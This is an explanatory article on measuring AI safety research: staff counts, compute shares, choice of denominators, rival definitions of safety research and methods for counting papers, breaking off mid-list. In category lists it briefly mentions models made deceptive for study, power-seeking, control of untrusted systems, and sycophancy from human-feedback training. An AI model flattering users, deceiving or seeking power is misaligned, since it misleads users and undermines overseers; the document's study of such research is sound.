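# How to measure how much AI safety research an organization produces

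## What it means to measure safety research

AI safety research is research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do some of it. One can measure how much an organization does by counting its publications on the subject, counting the people who work on it, finding out what share of the organization's computing power goes to it, or asking experts whether the work is good and has had any effect. These methods can produce very different results for the same organization. Most of the reasons also apply to measuring other kinds of research, though secrecy inside AI companies makes some of the problems worse.

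Funders want figures on safety research so they can find gaps, since a grant probably does more for a problem that companies neglect than for one they already study heavily. Researchers choosing a topic or an employer have a similar interest. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted the field's papers partly to find out where new work would be most valuable. Members of the public want to compare companies that all describe themselves as careful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect the companies themselves to need the data when they decide whether to put more into safety research and oversight.

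Governments and auditors have promises to check, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping AI systems much smarter than people aligned with human intentions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites this pledge and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the pledge is about computing power and the call is about money, a single statistic could not show whether a company had met both.

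The first measurements were of publications. Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in research from 2015 onward. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting on its own operations, including how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In November, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that all frontier companies regularly report such breakdowns and have outside auditors verify them.

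### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Research has inputs (people, money and computing power), outputs (such as papers, software tools and datasets) and outcomes (the resulting changes in the world). For safety research, the hoped-for outcome is AI systems that do less harm. Nearly everyone cares most about the outcome, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Statisticians faced this difficulty long before AI companies existed. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of an international standard for research statistics that dates from 1963, mostly contains rules for counting money and staff. It explains that the outputs and effects of research may take a long time to appear, and may appear elsewhere and benefit people other than those who did the work. Safety research has both problems. A method that one company invents for spotting dangerous behavior may prevent its first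 accident years later, at a competitor, and the prevented accident would leave no record to count.

People measure what they can and use it as a proxy for what they expect it to produce. They use staff numbers as a proxy for papers and tools, assuming that a hundred safety researchers produce more than ten do. That may not hold if managers keep moving the hundred onto product launches. They also use papers as a proxy for safer systems, but a published method doesn't make systems safer if no developer adopts it, and counting papers misses the work of engineers who fix a serious fault and never write it up.

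Inputs are therefore the furthest from what matters and often the easiest to confirm. Anthropic gave ease of confirmation as one reason for tracking computing power, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But computing power isn't a good proxy for every kind of work, since a researcher who writes about regulation or proves theorems on paper needs almost none. Chan and colleagues looked for ways to track how far AI has automated AI research, and concluded that no single metric would be enough but that several together could make up for one another's weaknesses. Using several metrics seems right for measuring safety research too.

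### Two working definitions

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. It is usually contrasted with safety research, but some of an AI company's work may be neither, such as adapting a model to predict the weather. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may be both, because the result is safer and also easier to sell. People disagree about where the line falls. Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and even they concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. A figure for safety research therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

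### Counting people and computing power

A plain count of staff, or headcount, treats someone who spends every Friday on safety the same as someone who spends all week on it. The full-time equivalent (FTE) corrects for this. One FTE is one person's full working time. The OECD's formula for research staff is

FTE = (number of people working full time on research) + (research hours of everyone else ÷ standard hours of one full-time worker).

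A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3. In another OECD example, someone who works 40% of normal hours for half the year and spends 60% of that time on research counts as 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

To apply the formula to safety, count only the time spent on safety research. Suppose a company has 40 people working full time on safety and 30 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on it. Together they make 40 + (30 × 1/5) = 46 full-time equivalents (FTE). A headcount could give 70, or 40 if it relied only on job titles. The FTE figure is the best of these, but it requires knowing how people divide their hours, which outsiders can rarely see.

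Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, has a comparable unit, the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip that does most of this work. An experiment that runs on 500 chips for two days uses 500 × 48 = 24,000 GPU-hours.

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so adding up raw hours can mislead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job with its chip type and hours, then convert the hours into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. It also proposes that companies publish the conversion ratios, which can change safety's measured share. Suppose a safety team uses 10,000 hours on H100s while capabilities teams use 90,000 hours on newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s. Safety has 10% of the raw hours but about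 4% of the converted hours (10,000 out of 235,000).

### Amounts and shares

A report can state an organization's safety research as an amount (46 FTE, 30 papers) or as a share of some total. Both figures can be correct even when one rises and the other falls, which is especially likely in a fast-growing field.

The amount of research on a topic can grow much faster than its share of the field's attention. Among the accepted papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined, safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 34 to 1,282. Their share rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, because the total number of accepted papers roughly tripled. Papers on AI ethics, which the study classified separately, nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

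The amount and share of safety research can diverge even faster inside a company. Gan models an AI lab that splits its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, with 5% going to safety. In the model's main scenario, the lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides twice as much compute for safety after that time. The lab could cut the share to 2.5% over those six months and still do as much safety computation as before.

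Whether to measure the amount of safety research or its share of an organization's work depends partly on one's view of the problem. If making AI safe means working through a more or less fixed list of questions, the amount matters, and how much else the company does matters little. If each stronger model brings new dangers, a constant amount of safety work becomes less adequate over time, and the share is more informative. Gan's model assumes the second view, with a lab's rate of learning about safety depending on the share of compute it devotes to safety and not on the amount. Nobody has settled this empirically, so it seems sensible to report both where possible. Reporting only shares also makes small organizations' contributions look larger than they are. A nonprofit with 15 researchers, all in safety, has a safety share of 100% but, measured by headcount, does less safety work than a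 company with 100 safety researchers among 1,000.

### Choosing the denominator

The share of a lab's resources that goes to safety depends on which total is chosen as the denominator. In Gan's model, safety gets 5% of all the lab's compute, including the 45% that serves customers. If only research compute is counted, safety gets 5 out of 55, or 9%.

Dean and Larsen's mock-up of a company disclosure has more categories, so the safety share can be calculated in more ways. In it, research with little or no benefit to capabilities takes 4% of all compute and capabilities research takes 64%, which makes the first about 6% of the compute used for research and development. Another 4% of all compute runs classifiers that screen for misuse by customers. A company that added those to its safety total could report 8% of all compute, although running a finished classifier is a safety measure and not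 obviously research. A further 7% of the chips sit idle, and whoever calculates the share has to decide whether to include them in the total.

The spread is even wider for money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. If $200 million of that had paid for safety experiments (a made-up figure), the safety share would be 4.9% of research compute spending, 2.9% of all compute spending, or 2.1% of total expenses. A percentage without its denominator is nearly useless for comparing companies. Anthropic's safety figure of about 6% for one week in July 2026, for example, is a share of its AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

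The denominator can also change over time, or stay fixed while the organization grows. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by the date of the announcement. A company that made such a promise and then tripled its compute could keep the promise with less than 7% of the new total. A promise of 20% of its current compute each year would then require three times as much.

### One lab, three safety shares

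A hypothetical but plausible lab employs 1,000 full-time research staff, 100 of whom work on safety. It keeps most of its capabilities work secret, so 30 of the 50 papers it published last year were on safety. Its research used 100 million GPU-hours, converted to a common chip, and 5 million of those went to safety projects.

| Unit | Safety research | All research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
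| Research staff (FTE) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Published papers | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Research compute (GPU-hours) | 5 million | 100 million | 5% |

All three percentages are accurate. The lab's press office would no doubt prefer 60%, and a critic would quote 5%.

The 60% is mainly a result of the lab's secrecy. Its 100 safety researchers published 30 papers, or 0.3 each, while the other 900 published 20, or about 0.02 each. If those 900 had published at the same rate as the safety researchers, they would have produced 270 papers, and the safety share would have been 30 out of 300, or 10%, the same as the staff figure. The publication share can also change when the lab's safety work does not. If the lab relaxed its publication rules next year and released 50 more capabilities papers, the share would drop from 60% to 30%. The count of 30 papers is still quite a good starting measure of what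 the lab contributes to public knowledge about safety.

The gap between safety's 10% share of researchers and its 5% share of compute is harder to interpret. Each safety researcher has 50,000 GPU-hours a year, while each of the others has about 106,000. Safety experiments may need less compute, since studying an existing model usually takes less than training a new one, or capabilities teams may get priority for chips. The table fits both explanations, so one would have to ask the researchers why the gap exists. It also doesn't measure the quality of the 30 papers.

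### The order of work

An evaluator should choose the question, the definition, the unit and the denominator before looking at any data. Otherwise, someone who has seen that different choices give 10%, 60% and 5% will be tempted to pick the definition and unit that give the answer they prefer.

The right way to measure safety research depends on the question being asked. "How much safety research does this lab do?" is too vague to answer, but "Does safety get a larger part of the lab's research time than it did last year?" is specific enough to point to a measure, which is safety FTEs as a share of all research staff. The evaluator still has to write down a definition of safety research, decide how it applies to the awkward cases, and use the same definition for both years. A funder looking for neglected problems would need a different measure, probably the amount of work on each topic, with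 no denominator.

The next steps are to collect the data and check it. When statisticians have to estimate research staff indirectly, the OECD strongly recommends comparing the estimate with reported research spending, since a large mismatch suggests an error in one of them. The usual check for publications is to read a sample. Juric and colleagues adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. The remaining tenth should not have counted, and this check cannot detect relevant papers that the search missed. Juric and colleagues listed over- and underestimation from the search terms among the limits of their study.

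The last step is to report the error along with the figure, which Dean and Larsen ask companies to do in their compute disclosures. Suppose a program labeled 32 of the invented lab's 50 papers as safety research, and a person then read all 50. The person finds that 3 of the 32 do not fit the definition and that the program missed 1 that does. The corrected count is 32 − 3 + 1 = 30. The lab should publish 60% as its share, along with the program's 64% and the two kinds of mistake behind the difference, so that others can judge how far to trust the same program on a collection too large for anyone to read.

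## Deciding which work counts as safety research

Anyone correcting a program's labels, as in the example of the lab's 50 papers, needs a rule for telling safety research from other work. The rule can depend on why researchers did the work, what the work is about, or what effect it will probably have. A project to stop chatbots from explaining how to make nerve gas counts as safety research under all three rules. For more ordinary projects, such as training a model to follow instructions, the answer often depends on the rule.

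### Purpose, subject and effect

Under a purpose rule, a project is safety research if the people doing it are trying to make AI safer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used such a rule as one of their criteria in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the academic literature. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. A purpose rule is easy to apply because most papers state their motivation near the beginning. It also doesn't require predicting whether the research will succeed, which helps with early-stage work that may take years to succeed or fail. Failed attempts to make AI safer still count as safety research, just as a failed trial of a cancer drug is still cancer research.

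Researchers don't control what others do with their results. In training on human feedback, developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers those people would rate highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that this began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users, which is a commercial advantage. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, thinks that safety-minded people who discuss how AI capabilities work often wrongly assume that capabilities researchers have already thought of anything they might say. One reason is that questions with many interlocking pieces can have many promising approaches.

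A rule based on purpose can also exclude work that makes models safer. If an engineer makes a model less prone to dangerous mistakes purely to keep customers, that work wouldn't count. And researchers who want their work to count can add a paragraph about safety to the introduction.

A subject rule relies on a list of topics, such as robustness or bias. Different people can apply the same list to thousands of papers with fairly consistent results, and a program can apply it to titles and abstracts. But one topic can cover projects with very different effects. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, one researcher might find signs that the model is deceiving its users, while another might find a wasteful component that engineers then remove to make the next model cheaper. Lists of topics also go out of date as researchers discover new problems.

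An effect rule classifies a project by its likely effects on safety and capabilities. It comes closest to what most people care about, and a company can't satisfy it just by describing its work differently. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because it requires predicting those effects, and experts will disagree about them.

Whether a project counts as safety research can depend on how strict the effect rule is. Suppose a project greatly reduces the chance of an accident but also brings the next generation of models forward by a week. It would pass a rule that requires the benefit to safety to outweigh the boost to capabilities, but fail a rule that excludes anything that boosts capabilities at all. The stricter rule could exclude most useful safety research, since people will generally pay more for a model they can trust.

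### Definitions for counting papers

People who count papers mostly classify them by subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes figures on AI research in its online Research Almanac. It found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it developed one with analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who tested successive drafts by labeling articles with them. Under this definition, a study counts if it is "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" in real-world use, with as few harmful side effects as possible.

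ETO explains several of these terms:

- "Focused on" means that safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The connection to safe operation also has to be direct. An article arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers to favor probably wouldn't count, but an article on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would.
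- "Intended functions" are those that the system's creators or deployers have in mind. If they haven't stated them, ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Designers of self-driving cars, for example, do not intend the cars to kill people.
- "Side effects" have to result directly from what a system does. Research on whether widespread use of AI might eventually destabilize governments doesn't count.

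ETO ordinarily counts research on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values and intentions, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing in the environments where people use AI systems. It also counts research on specifying goals that are hard to write down, implementing a particular conception of fairness, building systems that cooperate well with people, and measures such as governance and user training. It ordinarily leaves out general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, studies of AI safety research, and the use of AI against problems in other fields, such as crime. Public policy papers are less likely to count, which seems slightly inconsistent with including governance. If an article's subject is unclear, ETO assumes that the article isn't safety research.

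ETO made the definition broad on purpose. It warns that readers mainly worried about longer-term dangers may have a different body of research in mind.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), chose a narrower subject. They studied "safe AI development", which means developing AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". A paper had to meet three criteria:

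1. It had a strong association with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, meaning that the company published it on its website or that the first author listed the company as an affiliation.
2. It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
3. It was relevant to safe AI development, which the researchers judged from the title and abstract, or from the rest of the paper if they were unsure.

Only the last criterion concerns safety. To apply it consistently, Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 categories from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. Five cover ways of building better-behaved systems: improving human feedback where people struggle to judge a model's answers, robustness to unusual inputs, honesty, safety by design (for instance, with formal proofs), and "unlearning" dangerous abilities. Four cover ways of understanding systems: interpretability, tests for dangerous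 capabilities, studies of power-seeking, and "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. The remaining two cover the safety of several AI systems interacting and techniques for controlling an untrusted system.

The words "large-scale" and "development" exclude a lot of work. A biased credit-scoring system, for example, doesn't count as a large-scale accident. The definition also excludes fixes for systems already in use, ways of preventing model theft, and AI tools for cyberdefense, although Delaney and colleagues consider all of them potentially valuable.

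Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, thought that this focus on development missed too much. Their "safety and reliability" research covers technical and policy work from before a model's release to its everyday use, provided that it identifies or reduces harms or makes models safer or more reliable. Each paper goes into one of eight categories:

- Testing and evaluation, which includes performance benchmarks and audits of models' capabilities, risks, behavior and flaws.
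- Alignment before deployment, which means making systems behave in line with human values and intentions. It includes making them "functional, helpful, and harmless", as well as research on deception and power-seeking.
- Post-deployment risks and model traits, such as addictiveness, persuasiveness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and misuse for commercial gain.
- Ethics and bias, including harms to marginalized groups.
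- Multi-agent and agentic safety, for systems that act on their own or with one another.
- Interpretability and transparency, meaning methods for explaining how models behave and reach decisions.
- Policy and governance, including laws, standards and corporate disclosures.
- Privacy and security, which covers attacks on AI systems, misuse by bad actors, privacy violations and the theft of models.

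Some of these categories could admit a lot of capabilities research. A benchmark that measures how well models solve geometry problems is a performance benchmark, and a project that makes a chatbot more helpful is making it "functional, helpful, and harmless". Strauss and colleagues first selected papers with at least one safety-related word in the title or abstract, but their list included words as general as "evaluation", "testing" and "control". They then had a language model check which of these papers were about safety and reliability. It rejected about two-thirds of them, so the boundary depended a good deal on the model's judgment.

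A 2026 tracker of conference papers, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, draws the line elsewhere. A language model reads each title and abstract and puts the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment.
- Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI.
- Ethics and fairness.
- General capabilities.

The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, ranging from interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to biological risk and AI welfare. It also uses a seven-point scale to rate how central safety is to each paper.

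Only papers in the first class count as safety. An interpretability paper can therefore count while a paper on explainable AI doesn't, although both may try to explain why a model gave a certain answer. The tracker's creators call the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes inherently fuzzy, and they publish the language model's reasoning for every safety paper. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that even human judgments could contradict one another.

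### Definitions for limiting compute

Westover and Sheffield approached the problem from the other side. They want to restrict how much compute AI companies spend on improving capabilities, so they define "capabilities activities", and safety research matters mainly as something that the restriction should leave alone. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for the definition:

1. Substantially restricting the compute spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
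2. This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts largely agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities, would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated one because it would let companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and let people outside the companies keep using the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore sort activities into categories and exempt some, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both of these exemptions if they prove too difficult to police. Without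 the safety exemption, the definition might still provide a workable limit on capabilities, but it couldn't be used to measure safety research because the measured amount would be zero.

When a classification is doubtful, Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capabilities than excuse work that speeds up progress. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for capabilities and 10 for safety research that doesn't advance capabilities. A strict auditor wrongly counts 4 of the safety units as capabilities, and a lenient one wrongly counts 6 of the capabilities units as safety. The strict auditor's mistake may reduce the company's safety research, but the lenient auditor's mistake leaves a tenth of the capabilities work unrestricted, and that fraction will probably grow as the company learns which descriptions the auditor accepts.

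The preference makes less sense for someone who only wants to know how much safety research the company does. The strict auditor reports 6 units, which is 40% too low, and the lenient one reports 16, which is 60% too high. Neither error is obviously better. A safety figure from Westover and Sheffield's approach is best read as a minimum.

They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so it hardly matters how the definition classifies them. That is fine for limiting compute, but it would be a poor way to count staff, since a team of theorists could be classified either way.

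In their companion proposal, published the same day in November 2026, Dean and Larsen count as capabilities any compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Taken literally, this definition would count a safety project as capabilities if it had even a tiny benefit for capabilities. But Dean and Larsen also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, which would include that project. They don't think the exact definition matters much, as long as companies can't use compute from the non-capabilities category to produce large gains in capabilities.

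The two proposals have similar goals but would give auditors different jobs. Dean and Larsen's auditors would have to judge how each project affects capabilities. Westover and Sheffield's would mostly check which category an activity belongs to, and would accept that the category sometimes poorly predicts the activity's effect on capabilities. The second job seems easier to do consistently.

Safety research and non-capabilities R&D overlap only partly, though Dean and Larsen use the terms interchangeably in their summary. Non-capabilities R&D also includes work that isn't safety research, such as weather prediction. A new way of training models to be honest is safety research by most definitions, but it counts as capabilities research if it also makes the models more capable. A company's non-capabilities compute could therefore be more or less than the compute it uses for safety research.

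### Fairness, reliability and present harms

People also disagree about which harms safety research should try to prevent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that this idea may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, could mislead the public about what the field does, and may turn people who doubt the existential risks against safety measures in general. They see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer.

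To support this view, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed. The most common concern was noise and outliers in data, followed by inadequate monitoring and badly specified systems. This shows that many researchers work on everyday failures and describe their motivation as safety. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the method favored such papers. They searched a database for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with outliers. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss existential risk at length, and they acknowledge this omission.

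A simpler argument for a broad definition is that safety research should include work on the harms AI causes now. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits alleging that Character.ai chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A definition of safety research that excluded work to prevent this would be odd.

Reliability research is hard to classify. A medical chatbot that invents a dosage can injure someone, so reducing such errors prevents harm. But nearly every product has to be reliable to sell, so companies would work on reducing errors even if they cared nothing about safety. If all of that work counts, the total mostly reflects ordinary product development, and a funder can learn little from it about which problems companies neglect.

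Fairness has its own research community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) studied how separate it is from the safety community. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. By this method, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 were mixed.

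More than twice as many papers count as safety research under a broad definition as under a narrow one. Purely safety papers make up 2.8% of the original collection. Adding the mixed papers raises the share to 3.4%, and adding the ethics papers as well raises it to 6.3%.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. The two communities may be a little less isolated than that suggests, since 51% of the authors analyzed, all of whom had at least two papers, had a mixed record. Still, the separation was greater than chance would produce. Safety researchers were connected to ethics researchers by five or fewer co-author links in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

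Critics in AI ethics say that safety research's focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalized groups. Critics in AI safety say that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller don't take sides, and they point out that the two fields work on some of the same problems. For instance, safety researchers' work on interpretability resembles ethics researchers' work on transparency.

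It seems best to report research on fairness, reliability and catastrophic risk separately, and to add the counts up only for readers who want a broad total. If existential risk is drawing resources away from present harms, a combined total would hide it, because a fall in one could cancel out a rise in the other.

### Was training on human feedback good for safety?

Training on human feedback is probably the most important disputed case, because AI companies do so much of it. Those who count it as safety work can point to its origins and results. Delaney and colleagues judge it reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from giving offensive or insensitive replies. It also gave researchers a starting point for the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully evaluate. In one line of research, a weaker model evaluates a stronger one, as a stand-in for people overseeing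 an AI smarter than they are. In another, two AI systems debate and a person judges. Defenders can add that companies would have found some way to make chatbots useful anyway, so safety researchers shouldn't take much of the blame for faster progress.

One argument against counting this work as safety research is that helpful chatbots attract customers, whose payments help fund larger models. The safety benefit is also in doubt, because people give high ratings to answers that merely look good. Strauss and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others that found models tend to favor well-written, agreeable answers over better ones, probably because of human feedback. This problem may get worse as models take on work that their raters don't understand, even while the models still appear well behaved. And if companies would have made chatbots useful without safety researchers, they might well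 have made them polite too, in which case the researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame.

Settling the argument would require knowing how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of human feedback, how much safer it will be, and what companies would have done without human feedback, which nobody can observe. It may be more useful to divide the work up. Research on supervising answers that people can't easily check has a good claim to be safety research, and Delaney and colleagues define their category roughly this way. Routine tuning of a chatbot to please customers before a release has a much weaker claim.

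Outsiders may not see enough of the work that serves both safety and capabilities to decide how much of it counts as safety research. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, conjectures that AI companies have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their secrets about how they train models. Human feedback was the largest category among the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, so companies were publishing at least some research of this kind until mid-2024. But if Tan is right, counts of papers miss some of it, and the definition of safety research matters even more for anyone who can look inside a company, because they have more of this work to classify.

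### Six kinds of work under six definitions

Suppose a lab runs 500 research projects of equal size, and 100 of them belong to the six kinds in the table. Jailbreak defenses stop users from tricking a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. For Westover and Sheffield and for Dean and Larsen, "yes" means the work does not count as capabilities work, the closest their definitions come to safety research.

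| Kind of work | Projects | ETO | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Conference tracker | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving training on human feedback | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretability | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jailbreak defenses | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 10 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
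| Reducing hallucinations | 15 | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fairness audits | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total projects | 100 | 75–100 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 35–55 | 25–55 |
| Safety share of 500 projects | | 15–20% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 7–11% | 5–11% |

Some of these entries are judgment calls, especially in the last two columns, which depend on how a particular project affects capabilities. Interpretability is unclear in those columns because some of it could help engineers build better models. A dangerous-capability test with automatic scoring could double as training material, which would count against it under Dean and Larsen's stricter wording. Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow safety activities presumably covers such tests, since it would be of little use otherwise. ETO's entry for dangerous-capability testing is unclear because its list mentions testing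 in deployment environments, whereas companies often test for these capabilities before release. Its entry for reducing hallucinations is unclear because that work could count either as robustness or as a general improvement in accuracy.

For the same 100 projects, the lab's safety share is 20% under the broadest definition and could be as low as 5% under the strictest. Much of the gap comes from human feedback, which makes up 30 of the projects and counts as safety under four of the six definitions. Delaney and colleagues and the conference tracker have the same total partly by coincidence. If the lab also had projects on AI policy, the tracker could count them as safety, but Delaney and colleagues would not.

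The choice of definition can change which of two labs appears to do more safety research. Suppose one lab has 40 projects on human feedback and 10 on jailbreak defenses, while another of the same size has 10 on jailbreak defenses and 30 on fairness audits. The first lab has more safety projects under the conference tracker's definition (50 to 10), but the second has more under Dean and Larsen's (40 to 10). An evaluator who records what kind of work each project is, not just whether it counts as safety, can recalculate the totals under either definition without reclassifying the projects.

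## Estimating how much published AI research concerns safety

Safety research made up about 3% of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024, and about 8% of the papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026. Both figures are rough. The first covers about two million articles, too many for people to read, so a program has to classify them. The result depends on which articles people include, how they word the program's definition of safety research, and how often the program misclassifies an article.

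### Choosing the papers

A count starts with a corpus, the collection of papers to search. According to its *Documentation*, ETO's Merged Academic Corpus contains more than 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects, drawn from five databases. It includes preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. ETO's Research Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because ETO has lost access to much Chinese-language data, according to the Almanac's *Documentation*. Counts for the latest two years may also be too low, since databases take time to add new articles.

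Others count only conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their 12-conference corpus because preprints haven't been peer reviewed and many later become conference papers, which would then count twice. They included workshop papers that appeared in the conferences' proceedings. *Whose Safety?* used only main-track papers from ten conferences. It started with 69,344 papers and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract.

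The mix of conferences affects the result. In *Whose Safety?*, 76.5% of the papers came from machine learning conferences, 21.1% from language-processing conferences, and 2.5% from ethics conferences. Adding another large ethics conference would have lowered safety's share of the total even if safety researchers had published the same amount.

### Removing duplicates

A researcher may post a preprint, present a short version at a workshop and publish the final version at a conference, so the same work can appear several times in a corpus that combines databases. Duplicates inflate the safety share if they are more common among safety papers than among others. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 different papers, 50 of them on safety. If every safety paper appears twice but only half of the others do, the measured safety share is 100 out of 1,525, or 6.6%, when it should be 5%.

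ETO first removes accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, so that small differences in formatting don't prevent a match. It then treats two records as the same article if at least two of these four items match: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). A match on one of the four is enough if the year or the authors' last names also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical. It ignores any title, abstract or DOI that occurs more than ten times, because short, generic records cause many false matches.

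Suppose a preprint from 2023 and a conference paper from 2024 have the same title and authors but different abstracts. ETO would merge them and date the article to 2023, the earlier year. If the authors had changed the title and reference list as well, ETO would probably count two articles.

### Labeling a sample by hand

Next, people read a sample of the papers and label each one as safety research or not. The labels can help train a program that classifies papers, and they are the only way to measure its accuracy.

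ETO's staff labeled 2,806 articles from their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of these, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. That isn't very high, since two people who each called a third of the articles safety research at random would agree 56% of the time. The disagreement also limits how well anyone can test a program that labels articles, because for some of its apparent errors, a second person would have chosen the same label as the program.

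ETO's sample included recent articles from conferences, workshops and online collections with a connection to safety, so it wasn't a random sample of all AI articles. This makes sense for training, since a random sample of 2,806 AI articles would probably have contained fewer than a hundred on safety. But ETO's sample can't show how common safety research is, and it is a poor guide to how many mistakes a program will make on ordinary AI articles. Anyone planning a new count should label a second, random sample for testing.

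### Keywords

The oldest way to find safety papers is to search for words they tend to contain. Juric and colleagues refined their queries on Scopus, then ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. Keywords work best for topics with their own vocabulary, such as "adversarial examples" (inputs designed to make an AI system fail), and badly for topics that borrow common terms. Juric and colleagues couldn't find a query for verifiability that excluded enough irrelevant papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, left "distributional shift" off their keyword list. The phrase describes a safety problem, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained for, but it is common throughout machine learning.

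Keyword searches also go out of date, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. A keyword list from 2019 probably wouldn't include "jailbreak", so it would miss many recent papers on attacks against chatbots. The count could make safety research appear to slow down when researchers had only changed their vocabulary.

### Citation clusters

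Papers on the same topic tend to cite one another, even if they use different words. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used this to divide the scientific literature into clusters of papers with many citations between them. Toner and Acharya searched these clusters for safety research in four steps:

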